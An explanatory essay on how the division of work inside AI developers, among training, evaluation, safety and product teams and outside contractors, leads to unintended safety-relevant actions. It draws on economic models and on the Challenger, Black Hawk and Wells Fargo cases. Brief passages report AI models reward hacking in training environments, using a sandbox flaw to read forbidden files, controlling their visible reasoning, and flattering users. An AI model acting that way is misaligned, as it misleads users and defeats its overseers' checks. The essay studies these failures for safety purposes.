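# How organisational structure inside AI developers leads to unintended safety-relevant actions

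## How AI developers are divided and what counts as an unintended action

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains large AI models and deploys them in its own products or through other firms. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to The Information, and nobody in a company of that size can follow everything that goes into a model. Teams divide the work among themselves, contractors and partners. A *subunit* is any team, department, contractor or partner that acts for the developer with some freedom of its own.

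Dividing the work lets a company build things that no small group could, but it also separates the people who make decisions from those who have relevant information. A team may rewrite a chatbot's instructions without telling the staff who test it for harm, or a contractor may build a test that reaches real computers, and the company's leaders may learn of it only afterwards. Economists, sociologists and accident investigators have long studied this problem in older industries. The evidence on AI developers is newer, and much of it comes from the developers themselves.

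### One model, from training to use

Work on a model starts with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which other staff have collected and cleaned. These runs are large and there are only a handful a year, so a team that wants to add an improvement must fit it into one of them. That description comes from the researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Lambert calls the structure of the leading laboratories' training teams a closely guarded secret and relies partly on off-the-record conversations with their leaders, so the details are hard to check.

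A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so post-training teams train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating is the *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several signals, for instance on whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Staff test many small changes separately before combining them into one model. Post-training is itself often divided among teams. Lambert reports that reasoning teams commonly work apart from the rest, and that a large developer can assign the model's character to yet another team.

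Much of the practice material comes from outside the developers. A *training environment* is a task with an automatic score, such as a piece of buggy software and a program that checks whether the model has fixed it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work with these environments for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found that specialised start-ups, older data-labelling firms and the developers' own staff all build them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The sellers do not always know how a developer uses what they sell. On the buying side, one researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were not handing the work to a language model.

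Badly built training environments encourage *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as its designer intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model with different safeguards, describes a simple case. Some tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common ones. When Anthropic checked all the environments in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface, it found that about half encouraged or allowed reward hacking.

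*Evaluation*, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, comes next. In May 2025 OpenAI listed automatic tests, chats in which staff judge how the model feels to use, safety tests, and trials on a small number of users. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, so a tester could find a real fault and have no power to delay a launch.

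When a model can operate a computer, such tests need a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. How well it is sealed depends on whoever built it, which may be an infrastructure team or another company. One of Anthropic's outside partners let the model send code to a program that ran outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials the model used this to read files it should not have reached. Evaluators also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This may become less informative, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all the company's earlier models.

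Safety teams look for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Their place in the company varies between developers and changes over time. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who runs both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had brought "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The move should let them see problems sooner, but it also puts them under someone who is responsible for research output.

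A new model's first users are usually the developer's own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the company before anyone outside has access. Security staff, who guard the model against theft and control access, and infrastructure staff, who run the machines, therefore matter well before launch. Before Anthropic let staff at large use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it set aside 24 hours to check the model for harmful behaviour, which it had not done for any previous model.

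Product teams build the application that the public sees. At OpenAI, some of these teams organise around a user problem and a metric, and in many cases software engineers post-train models themselves, according to the newsletter Engineering Leadership. Product staff may also edit the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Editing it can change a finished model's behaviour without retraining. To undo a faulty update in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began a full return to the older model, which took about 24 hours. Because system prompt edits are so quick, a small group can also change a model's behaviour before many colleagues have looked at the change.

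Lawyers check contracts and legal duties. Outside testers, some of them government bodies, may also try a version of the model before a release committee or a senior executive decides whether to launch it. The rules for that decision differ between developers. Distribution partners, such as cloud companies and firms that build the model into their own software, supply the model to customers.

Developers seldom publish how they judge and promote their staff, so outsiders must mostly infer what a group is rewarded for from the work it does. The table lists these inferences for a typical developer.

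| Subunit | Likely rewarded for | Sees well | Often does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stronger model from a given budget | Training data, progress of the run | How products will use the model |
| Post-training | Higher test scores, answers users prefer | Reward signals | Flaws in purchased environments |
| Evaluation | Results before the launch date | Test scores | Changes made after the test |
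| Safety | Harms found and reduced | Dangerous abilities, misuse | Small updates that skip review |
| Security | No thefts or break-ins | Access records | What a test asks a model to do |
| Infrastructure | Reliable, cheap computing | Load and failures | The purpose of each job |
| Product | Usage, revenue, few complaints | Customer behaviour | Unpublished safety findings |
| Legal | Few lawsuits and fines | Contracts, legal duties | Technical detail |
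| Release committee | Timely launches without scandal | Summaries from other teams | Doubts that the summaries omit |
| Outside testers | Useful findings, further access | The version they receive | Later versions, training data |
| Data contractors | Tasks that the developer accepts | Their own tasks | What the model learns from them |
| Distribution partners | Sales | Their own customers | The reasons for a model change |

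Information can go missing between these groups although everyone is honest, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

### Three tests for an unintended action

A developer can do harm for reasons that have little to do with its internal divisions. An *unintended action* is an action by a subunit that meets three tests:

1. The leadership did not order it.
2. The leadership would not have approved it had it known the facts.
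3. The subunit's incentives, information or authority helped to cause it.

The leadership means the board, the chief executive and anyone they have given the final say. An order has to be fairly specific to count. An executive who demands a launch by Friday has not ordered a team to skip a safety test, even if the team skips one to meet the date. But if the executive knew the date left no time for the test, it is hard to argue that knowing the facts would have changed anything.

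The second test is the most difficult to apply because it concerns a decision that nobody made. "The facts" have to be those that someone working for the company knew at the time or could have found with ordinary checks. If they included the outcome, every risky action that turned out badly would count as unintended. A chief executive who accepts a one-in-fifty chance of harm has still intended the action, even if the harm occurs and they regret it. An action also fails the test if leaders never asked about a danger but would have gone ahead had they known about it.

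The third condition is that the action would have been less likely if the subunit had had different rewards, more information or less freedom. A fault that no one in the field yet knew how to detect would not qualify.

Four invented cases illustrate these distinctions. In the first, a product team earns credit for reducing complaints that a chatbot refuses too much. On a Friday, it adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to believe users who say they are nurses. The company requires review of new models but not of prompts. The safety team has results showing that, with such an instruction, the model will give dangerous drug doses to anyone who claims to be a nurse, but nobody asks for them, and by Sunday the chatbot has harmed someone. This is a team's mistake, and it meets all three tests. The leaders did not know about the line and would have rejected it. The team had a reason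 to add it, could do so without approval, and had not seen the evidence against it.

Suppose that an engineer with a grudge adds the line to hurt the company. The leadership neither ordered this nor would have approved it. The motive is the engineer's own, so whether the sabotage meets the third test depends on who had the authority to change the prompt. If one person could change it without a colleague's approval, the company's division of authority helped to cause the harm. If the engineer had to break into a colleague's account to get past a sound approval rule, the sabotage fails the test and is a matter of crime and security.

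In another version, the safety team's results reach the chief executive before Friday. The executive reads them, judges that few people will lie about being nurses, and approves the line because a rival's chatbot refuses less. The prompt and the harm are the same, but the action was intended because the leadership knowingly accepted the risk. Developers openly reserve the power to accept such risks. Under OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

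In the last case, an evaluation team hires a contractor to test whether a model can break into a simulated company. The evaluators assume that the contractor has cut the test off from the internet, while the contractor assumes that the developer's infrastructure team has done so. Nobody has, and the model breaks into a real company. No person chose that target and a model is not a subunit, so the action to examine is running the test without cutting it off from the internet, which a subunit did. That action meets all three tests, because each group lacked a fact it could have learned with one telephone call. The model's own tendencies matter too, and better training might have prevented the break-in, so a case can have both a technical and an organisational cause.

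### Why a mistake and an accepted risk look alike from outside

A user harmed by the line about nurses could not tell the team's mistake from the chief executive's gamble, because the prompt and the chatbot's answers would be the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether a set of test results reached one person before Friday, and the evidence of that is in private messages and staff members' memories.

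The company's explanation may not settle whether an action was intended. Leaders have a motive to describe a risk that the chief executive took with other people's safety as a junior team's mistake, because the mistake usually sounds more forgivable. They can also have a motive to describe a mistake as a deliberate risk, since a company may prefer looking bold to looking out of control.

Even a developer's basic structure can be disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leads for each subject report to the head of safety. Both sides agree that separate leads now handle separate risks, but they disagree about whether a team still exists, and outsiders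 cannot check. Contracts can further limit what outsiders learn. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it could not fully describe two observations by outside partners because doing so required a third party's approval.

Even a candid company account can leave unclear who knew about a problem before launch. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT because it made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company later disclosed that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had launched anyway because trial users liked the model. But OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model" and named no one, so a reader cannot tell whether the testers' doubts reached the chief executive or only the people running the launch.

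## Economic models of incentives and approval rules

Economists have built mathematical models in which honest, sensible employees produce results their leaders did not want. Some models deal with what a company rewards, and others with who may approve a decision and who understands it. They show what follows from a few assumptions, but not how often real companies behave that way, and several of the assumptions fit AI developers poorly.

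### Rewarding speed when safety is hard to measure

The *multitask problem* arises when rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled it mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover. Something similar happened at the bank Wells Fargo, where staff met sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not requested.

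In the model, an employee decides how much effort to give each task. Effort benefits the company but is a burden to the employee. The company sees only imperfect measures of this effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with those measures.

Take an engineer who can work on getting a model out sooner (speed effort, e₁) or on checking it for harm (safety effort, e₂). Suppose the personal cost of this work is

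½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squares make each additional unit of effort on a task harder than the last. γ measures how much the two tasks compete. When it is positive, work on one makes work on the other harder, for instance because both take time from the same working day. Here γ is 0.5. The engineer earns a₁ for each unit of speed effort and a₂ for each unit of safety effort. We hold a₂ at 0.4. This reward might be professional pride and occasional thanks, which the company cannot easily increase because it cannot see how carefully anyone checks.

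The engineer chooses the efforts that maximise a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ minus the cost. At the best choice, the reward for a little more of each task equals its extra cost:

a₁ = e₁ + γe₂

a₂ = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations gives

e₁ = (a₁ − γa₂) / (1 − γ²)

e₂ = (a₂ − γa₁) / (1 − γ²)

If both rewards are 0.4, each effort is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.75, or about 0.27. If the company then doubles the reward for speed to 0.8, speed effort rises to (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.80 and safety effort falls to (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.75 = 0, even though the reward for safety has not changed. The engineer is now so busy that even the first bit of checking costs 0.4 per unit, which is all that it earns. Nobody told the engineer to stop checking, and a leader who looks only at the speed measure will see that it has tripled.

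One remedy is to pay less for speed. Suppose that a unit of effort on either speed or safety is worth 1 to the company, and that the company can measure speed perfectly. If the tasks did not compete, it should pay 1 for each unit of speed. With γ at 0.5, each extra unit of speed effort displaces half a unit of safety effort, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula the best reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The engineer then supplies 0.4 units of speed effort and 0.2 of safety effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a builder's care is essential to the job but impossible to measure, so a fixed wage is best even though the homeowner could easily check whether the builder finished on time.

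The company can also restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why bureaucracies impose rigid rules on work that is hard to measure. A *release gate*, which blocks a model or change until a named person or group approves it, can have a similar effect. If nothing ships without a safety test, skipping the test no longer saves time. The gate does much less to stop an engineer from running the test badly.

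The other main remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a company should give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, even if their abilities are identical. The first employee can have strong incentives, while the second should have weaker ones. In the example, an engineer who works only on speed still supplies 0.8 units of effort for a reward of 0.8, and a colleague who only checks for harm supplies 0.4 units for the old reward of 0.4, which restores the safety checks.

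Separating the tasks requires a second salary, however, and may not be possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that a company cannot always separate quality from output. An engineer who sets the weights of the reward signals in post-training affects both a model's usefulness and its safety with one decision. Separation also has a drawback that the economic model does not include, because the engineer who builds the system may know things that the checker needs but now gains nothing by passing them on. The hypothetical product team that wrote the line about nurses worked under this kind of division.

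Many staff at AI developers care about safety for its own sake. The model has some room for this, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. But in the version behind their fixed-wage result, employees on a fixed wage do not mind which task they do, and any bonus for one task takes all their effort away from the other. That is too extreme for someone who joined a company to make AI safe. Suppose the engineer's own concern raises the value of a unit of safety effort from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling the reward for speed from 0.4 to 0.8 then still cuts safety effort from 0.80 to 0.53, although the engineer does much more checking than without that concern. The model also treats concern for safety as fixed, but a company that promotes its fastest people may gradually lose those who care most about safety.

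Whether the tasks compete at all matters more. Good automatic tests can help engineers find faults sooner and so release sooner, which would make γ negative. If γ is −0.5 and the reward for safety stays at its original 0.4, doubling the reward for speed *raises* safety effort from 0.80 to 1.07. γ is probably negative for some safety tasks and positive for others within the same company. A fast test that runs on every change helps the people shipping it, while two weeks of outside testing before a launch delays them.

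### How many teams should have to approve

When different people judge speed and safety, the company needs a rule for combining their judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares two such rules. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain accepts it. In a *polyarchy*, a proposal that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and a single acceptance is enough. If each of two reviewers independently accepts a certain kind of proposal with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is larger unless p is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good proposals and more bad ones, so the better rule depends on whether accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one.

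A company can become a polyarchy by accident if it gives several teams the technical means to change a live model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the danger using a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the group, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. If any one of them may act, the person with the highest estimate effectively decides, and the larger the group, the higher that estimate is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

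In a simple example, five teams at a developer are considering a harmful release with a true value of −1. Each team's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so each team has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. If any team can release on its own, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.16⁵, or about 0.01%.

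Unanimity has a price, though. Take a good release, with a value of +1, which each team favours with probability 0.84. All five favour it only 0.84⁵ of the time, or 42%, so the company blocks more than half of its good releases. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic team now decides for everyone. The rules in between do better on one count or the other:

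| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a simple majority rule is best if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, and if releasing everything would bring as much harm as benefit. The worse the proposals are on average, the more approvals the company should require.

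Their condition for unanimity is demanding. Requiring a fifth approval changes the outcome only when exactly four teams are in favour, which is about 145 times as likely for a good release as for a harmful one. If half of all proposals were harmful, unanimity would be the best rule only if the loss from a harmful release were more than about 145 times the gain from a good one. If one proposal in a hundred were harmful, the loss would have to be over 14,000 times the gain. A release that might help someone make a biological weapon could well meet that standard, but a change that makes a chatbot slightly ruder would not, which is a reason to have different approval rules for different dangers.

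When all five members of a committee study every proposal, each proposal needs five reviews. If the teams instead review in turn and stop at the first refusal, a harmful release in the example needs 1.2 reviews on average and a good one 3.6. However, Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in turn takes longer, and the delay can hurt a developer whose competitors are close.

There are less drastic ways to reduce the unilateralist's curse than giving teams vetoes. Assigning the decision to one team, even one chosen arbitrarily, cuts the chance of the harmful release from 58% to 16%. Teams that cannot consult one another can each require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the value of actions varies around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this threshold should be zero for someone deciding alone, 0.54 with two possible actors and 1 with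 four. They also find that a majority vote works nearly as well as knowing the action's true value.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also raises an objection to its own advice that individuals defer to the group. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the whole principle. Inside an AI developer, the objection is strongest for people who want to raise an alarm. A company can require several approvals for a release and still let any one employee report a danger, since a false alarm usually does far less damage than a harmful release.

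### When reviewers make the same mistake

The figure of 0.01% comes from multiplying five error rates, which is valid only if the teams' mistakes are independent. At an AI developer they often will not be, because one evaluation team may run the tests and the product, security and legal teams and the release committee may all read its summary. If the tests do not look for a certain harm, all of these groups will miss it.

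Suppose that the five teams in the example all follow one shared test in a fraction c of cases and otherwise judge independently. If the shared test is also wrong 16% of the time, each team's overall error rate is still 16%, but the chance that all five approve the harmful release becomes 0.16c + (1 − c)0.16⁵. If the teams follow the shared test in one case in ten, the chance is 1.6%, about 150 times the original figure. It rises to 8% if they follow the test in half of cases, and to 16%, the same as for a single team, if they always follow it. The good release also passes more often, 63% of the time instead of 42% when c is one half.

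So a sixth team adds very little protection if it reads the same summary, but it can add a lot if it has its own evidence. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update were an independent source of this kind. Reviewing teams may also share a blind spot if one executive picks all their heads. Sah and Stiglitz find a related effect in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), where the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised.

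Reviewers also behave differently when they know that others will check after them. Sah and Stiglitz show that members of a hierarchy will sensibly set a lower bar than members of a polyarchy, where one member's acceptance is final. A lower bar at each stage lets more good proposals survive the whole chain, so setting one need not be laziness. But it means that a team's error rate when it decides alone is a poor guide to its error rate as one of five. If each team in the example lowered its bar until it accepted 40% of harmful releases, the chance that all five would accept a harmful release would be about 1%, a hundred times the original figure.

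Both models assume that all reviewers want the same thing and make only honest mistakes. But a product team whose bonus depends on the launch errs towards release, so its approval is weaker evidence that the release is safe. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers also exchange little more than a yes or a no. Real teams can explain their doubts, which are often more useful than their votes. The developer can then fix the AI model or release it to a few users first. Being able to explain doubts and act on them makes real review better than the economic models suggest.

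The unanimity example also assumes that every change reaches the reviewers. Suppose instead that one harmful change in twenty goes live with only one team's approval, perhaps because the review rules cover new models but not edits to the system prompt. That team wrongly favours a harmful change 16% of the time, so this route alone lets through 0.8% of all harmful changes, far more than the 0.01% that pass unanimous review. The company would then gain more from closing this route than from adding reviewers.

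### When the leader signs but the subunit decides

An approval rule states who has the right to decide, but that person may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Real authority depends on information. A leader can always overrule a subunit, but a leader who knows little about the options may do better by accepting the subunit's proposal than by choosing for themselves.

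In their model, the leader and the subunit both spend effort to find out which of several projects is best. The leader learns the answer with probability E and the subunit with probability e. An informed leader picks the project best for the company. If only the subunit is informed, it proposes the project it likes best and the leader approves. The subunit therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose it is informed 80% of the time. A leader with two subunits might understand 60% of their proposals, which leaves the subunits in control of 32% of decisions. With a dozen subunits, the leader might understand only 10%, which raises the subunits' share to 72%, even though the leader has the same formal authority and still approves every decision.

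People work harder at understanding a problem when an overloaded leader is unlikely to overrule them, which helps explain why companies tolerate overload. Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best to give its leader somewhat more subunits than the burden of supervision alone would justify, because a busy leader cannot keep interfering. Laboratory experiments have since tested how people delegate and hold on to such authority.

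Urgency has a similar effect to overload. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation uses up a larger share of its useful life, so the leader investigates less before approving it. This plausibly describes a company racing to release an AI model before a rival does. Bonuses can also reduce checking. In the model, a subunit with a stronger financial stake in a project's success works harder to find a successful project, and the leader, who keeps less of the profit, has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole mention General Electric in the 1980s, where head office paid little attention to the managers of its mature businesses and controlled them through budgets and bonuses. Where safety is hard to measure, this could make the multitask problem worse, because the bonus that draws a team away from safety would also make its leader less likely to notice.

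Leaders who can overrule a subunit may hear less from it. Aghion and Tirole consider a subunit that has information that would make the leader's own investigation easier. If the two want very different things, the subunit does better to keep quiet, because a well-informed leader would overrule it more often. A subunit with the final say can't be overruled, so it may share more. Giving a chief executive a veto over risky launches could therefore make product teams slower to mention early doubts, unless the company separately requires them to report those doubts.

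An executive's signature is weak evidence that leadership intended a release, although anyone who approves proposals without reading them accepts some risk of approving a bad one.

The model fits AI worst in its assumption about harm. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the subunit's favourite project is less good for the leader than the best one, but never worse than doing nothing. A harmful AI release can be much worse than doing nothing. Rubber-stamping can still make sense if harmful proposals are rare. Suppose that 99 out of 100 proposals each bring a gain of 1 and the other causes a loss of 50. A leader who cannot tell them apart gains 49 by approving them all and nothing by rejecting them all. If the loss were above 99, rejecting them all would be better.

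In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole suggest that a leader in this position would do better to refuse approval until the subunit provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. The leader then needs to understand only that evidence, not the whole proposal. But this works only with what they call hard information, which the leader can verify without effort or expense. A subunit at an AI developer can supply such evidence that a model passed a particular test. It is much harder to verify that the test would have caught the danger, and often the subunit does not know that either.

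## Investigations of accidents and misconduct in other industries

NASA, the US space agency, had an approval rule much like the one Aghion and Tirole suggest. Before each space shuttle launch, the firms that built the shuttle had to certify that their parts were ready to fly. The shuttle Challenger still broke apart in January 1986 with seven people aboard. After such a disaster, investigators can read the messages and question the people involved, so they can often establish who knew what at the time and what each group thought it was doing. Researchers and official inquiries have done this for Challenger, a friendly-fire shooting, a bank scandal and an oil-well blowout, and in all four cases they traced much of the harm to how the organisation divided its work.

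### A launch that the engineers opposed

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. In a teleconference the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers used data from earlier flights to advise against flying below 53°F. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later.

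Certification normally required a contractor to show that its part was safe, but that evening the engineers had to show that theirs was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to persuade anyone.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that the officials who made the final launch decision had not heard about the recent trouble with the joints, Thiokol's original written advice against launching, or the engineers' continued opposition after their managers changed sides. They also did not clearly understand the concerns of another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The commission judged that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, so NASA's safety staff could not have told them either.

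Diane Vaughan was working on a paper about secrecy in organisations when the space shuttle Challenger was lost, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. She expected to find misconduct because the official record suggested that managers had knowingly risked lives. After reading the original documents, she concluded that the commission that investigated the accident had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes people who mostly followed their organisation's procedures.

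Vaughan attributes the officials' ignorance to structural secrecy, in which information can be lost between divisions without anyone hiding it. Reports at NASA passed through several levels of management, and each level shortened them for the next. Senior officials had many other systems to review and relied on specialists to tell them which problems mattered. Once Thiokol and NASA's booster managers had agreed to launch, they considered the matter settled at their level. The people above them received a recommendation to fly, without the argument behind it.

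Vaughan's other explanation, *normalisation of deviance*, covers the years before that evening. It is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The joint's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When gas scorched a seal, engineers could study it only after the boosters came back, because they had no readings from the joints in flight. They looked for a cause, applied a remedy such as heat-resistant putty, and worked out that the seal had held with some margin. The next shuttle returned safely, which seemed to prove them right. After that, new damage alarmed them only if it was worse than the damage they had already accepted.

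The Presidential Commission judged the same history more harshly. It found that Thiokol had not accepted what early tests implied about the joint, that NASA had not accepted its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable, and that as the problem grew, NASA minimised it in briefings to management. Minimising a problem means at least partly hiding it, which structural secrecy does not require. Vaughan and the commission agree on what top officials did not know but differ over what middle managers believed, which is hard to establish from documents.

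The launch itself fails the first test for an unintended action because senior officials ordered it. The managers' recommendation to fly, which left out the engineers' objection, is a better candidate. It passes the first test because nobody at the top had ordered the omission, and the second because of the commission's judgement about what the officials would have done. It also passes the third, because the managers could leave the objection out only by standing between the engineers and the officials.

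In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, after foam insulation broke off during launch and damaged its wing. Investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted scorched O-rings. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that drew this parallel, so the parallel is not independent evidence for her theory.

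### Two services over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The same Air Force radar plane, an AWACS, was controlling both flights.

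Scott Snook, an Army officer who had survived friendly fire, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributes it to *practical drift*, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

When commanders set up the operation in 1991, they wrote rules for coordinating all the aircraft. For the next three years, the Army and Air Force units mostly worked separately, and each adapted its habits to its own job. One rule required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but Army helicopter crews, who carried people between remote sites, regularly went in first. Inside the zone, they kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for aircraft outside it. Aboard the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it, but neither routinely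 tracked the helicopters.

These habits caused no trouble while the units operated separately. But each unit still relied on the others to follow rules it no longer followed itself. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone ahead of them, and the helicopter crews believed that the AWACS was looking after them. The day's flight order gave no details of the helicopters. The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that the AWACS controller therefore did not tell the fighter pilots about them.

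Practical drift can happen without any warning sign, which makes it harder to notice than the normalisation of deviance. NASA's engineers saw scorched seals and had to explain them, but an Army crew that entered the zone early had no similar evidence of a problem, because the flight had gone well.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest unintended action. Commanders had authorised pilots to fire on hostile aircraft, but none would have approved firing on these helicopters, and the pilots didn't know something that others in the same operation knew. Senior officers still shared some of the blame. The helicopters had gone in early often enough for an attentive commander to notice, and the military's 21-volume investigation found mistakes by almost everyone, from the commander of the operation down to the pilots. The Air Force court-martialled only one person, AWACS officer Jim Wang, and the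 court acquitted him.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo staff who opened accounts that customers had not requested were rewarded in a way that the multitask model predicts will distort effort. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate, which held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

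The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales goals that its leaders expected only half of its regions to meet. Reports ranked managers against one another, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a goal. Employees who cheated blamed this pressure more often than their bonuses. The directors thought the bonuses also made the problem worse, because they gave sales too much weight compared with customer service.

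A consultant measured the damage by the *funding rate*, the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet, and passed 95% by 2016. The bank began easing its goals in 2013 but also began looking harder for cheating at about the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. The January figures are better evidence of the goals' effect. Every January the division ran a sales drive with higher daily targets, and in each year from 2008 the rate for that month was below average. January may be unusual for other reasons, but staff and rules did not change much from one month to the next.

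The funding rate also complicates the economic explanation, which assumes that quality is hard to measure. The division used this rate as a rough measure of quality and still kept the goals. Its leaders feared that stricter standards would also reduce sales of accounts that customers wanted.

Senior managers elsewhere in the bank left the division alone, following the motto "run it like you own it". The division's risk managers answered mainly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and the company's chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade her. Personnel staff had records of dismissals, complaints and turnover but no means of combining them. Lawyers dealt with lawsuits one at a time. Auditors found most of the controls effective and did not think it was their job to ask why employees were cheating. As late as 2015, many of these people believed that an unauthorised account did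 not harm a customer if it caused no fees or penalties.

That is structural secrecy, but Wells Fargo's directors also found deliberate concealment. Tolstedt and the division's risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board, probably because they wanted to handle the problem their own way. In May 2015 a board committee that had asked for the total received a presentation mentioning 230 dismissals, although there had been 1,327 in 2014 alone. The board learned only through legal settlements in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over sales practices since 2011.

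Whether the fake accounts were unintended depends on the year and on which leaders are considered. The board ended the sales goals within days of learning the total, which suggests it would not have approved of the accounts had it known earlier. Tolstedt effectively controlled the goals and kept them even though she knew they produced poor accounts. The chief executive, John Stumpf, blamed a few bad employees even after a newspaper exposed the practice in 2013, and he left Tolstedt to fix it. By then he had enough information to investigate, so the later accounts look more like a risk he accepted than an unintended result.

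As early as 2004, the bank's internal investigators concluded that staff felt unable to meet their goals without "gaming the system", according to a passage of the report quoted by Shared Assessments.

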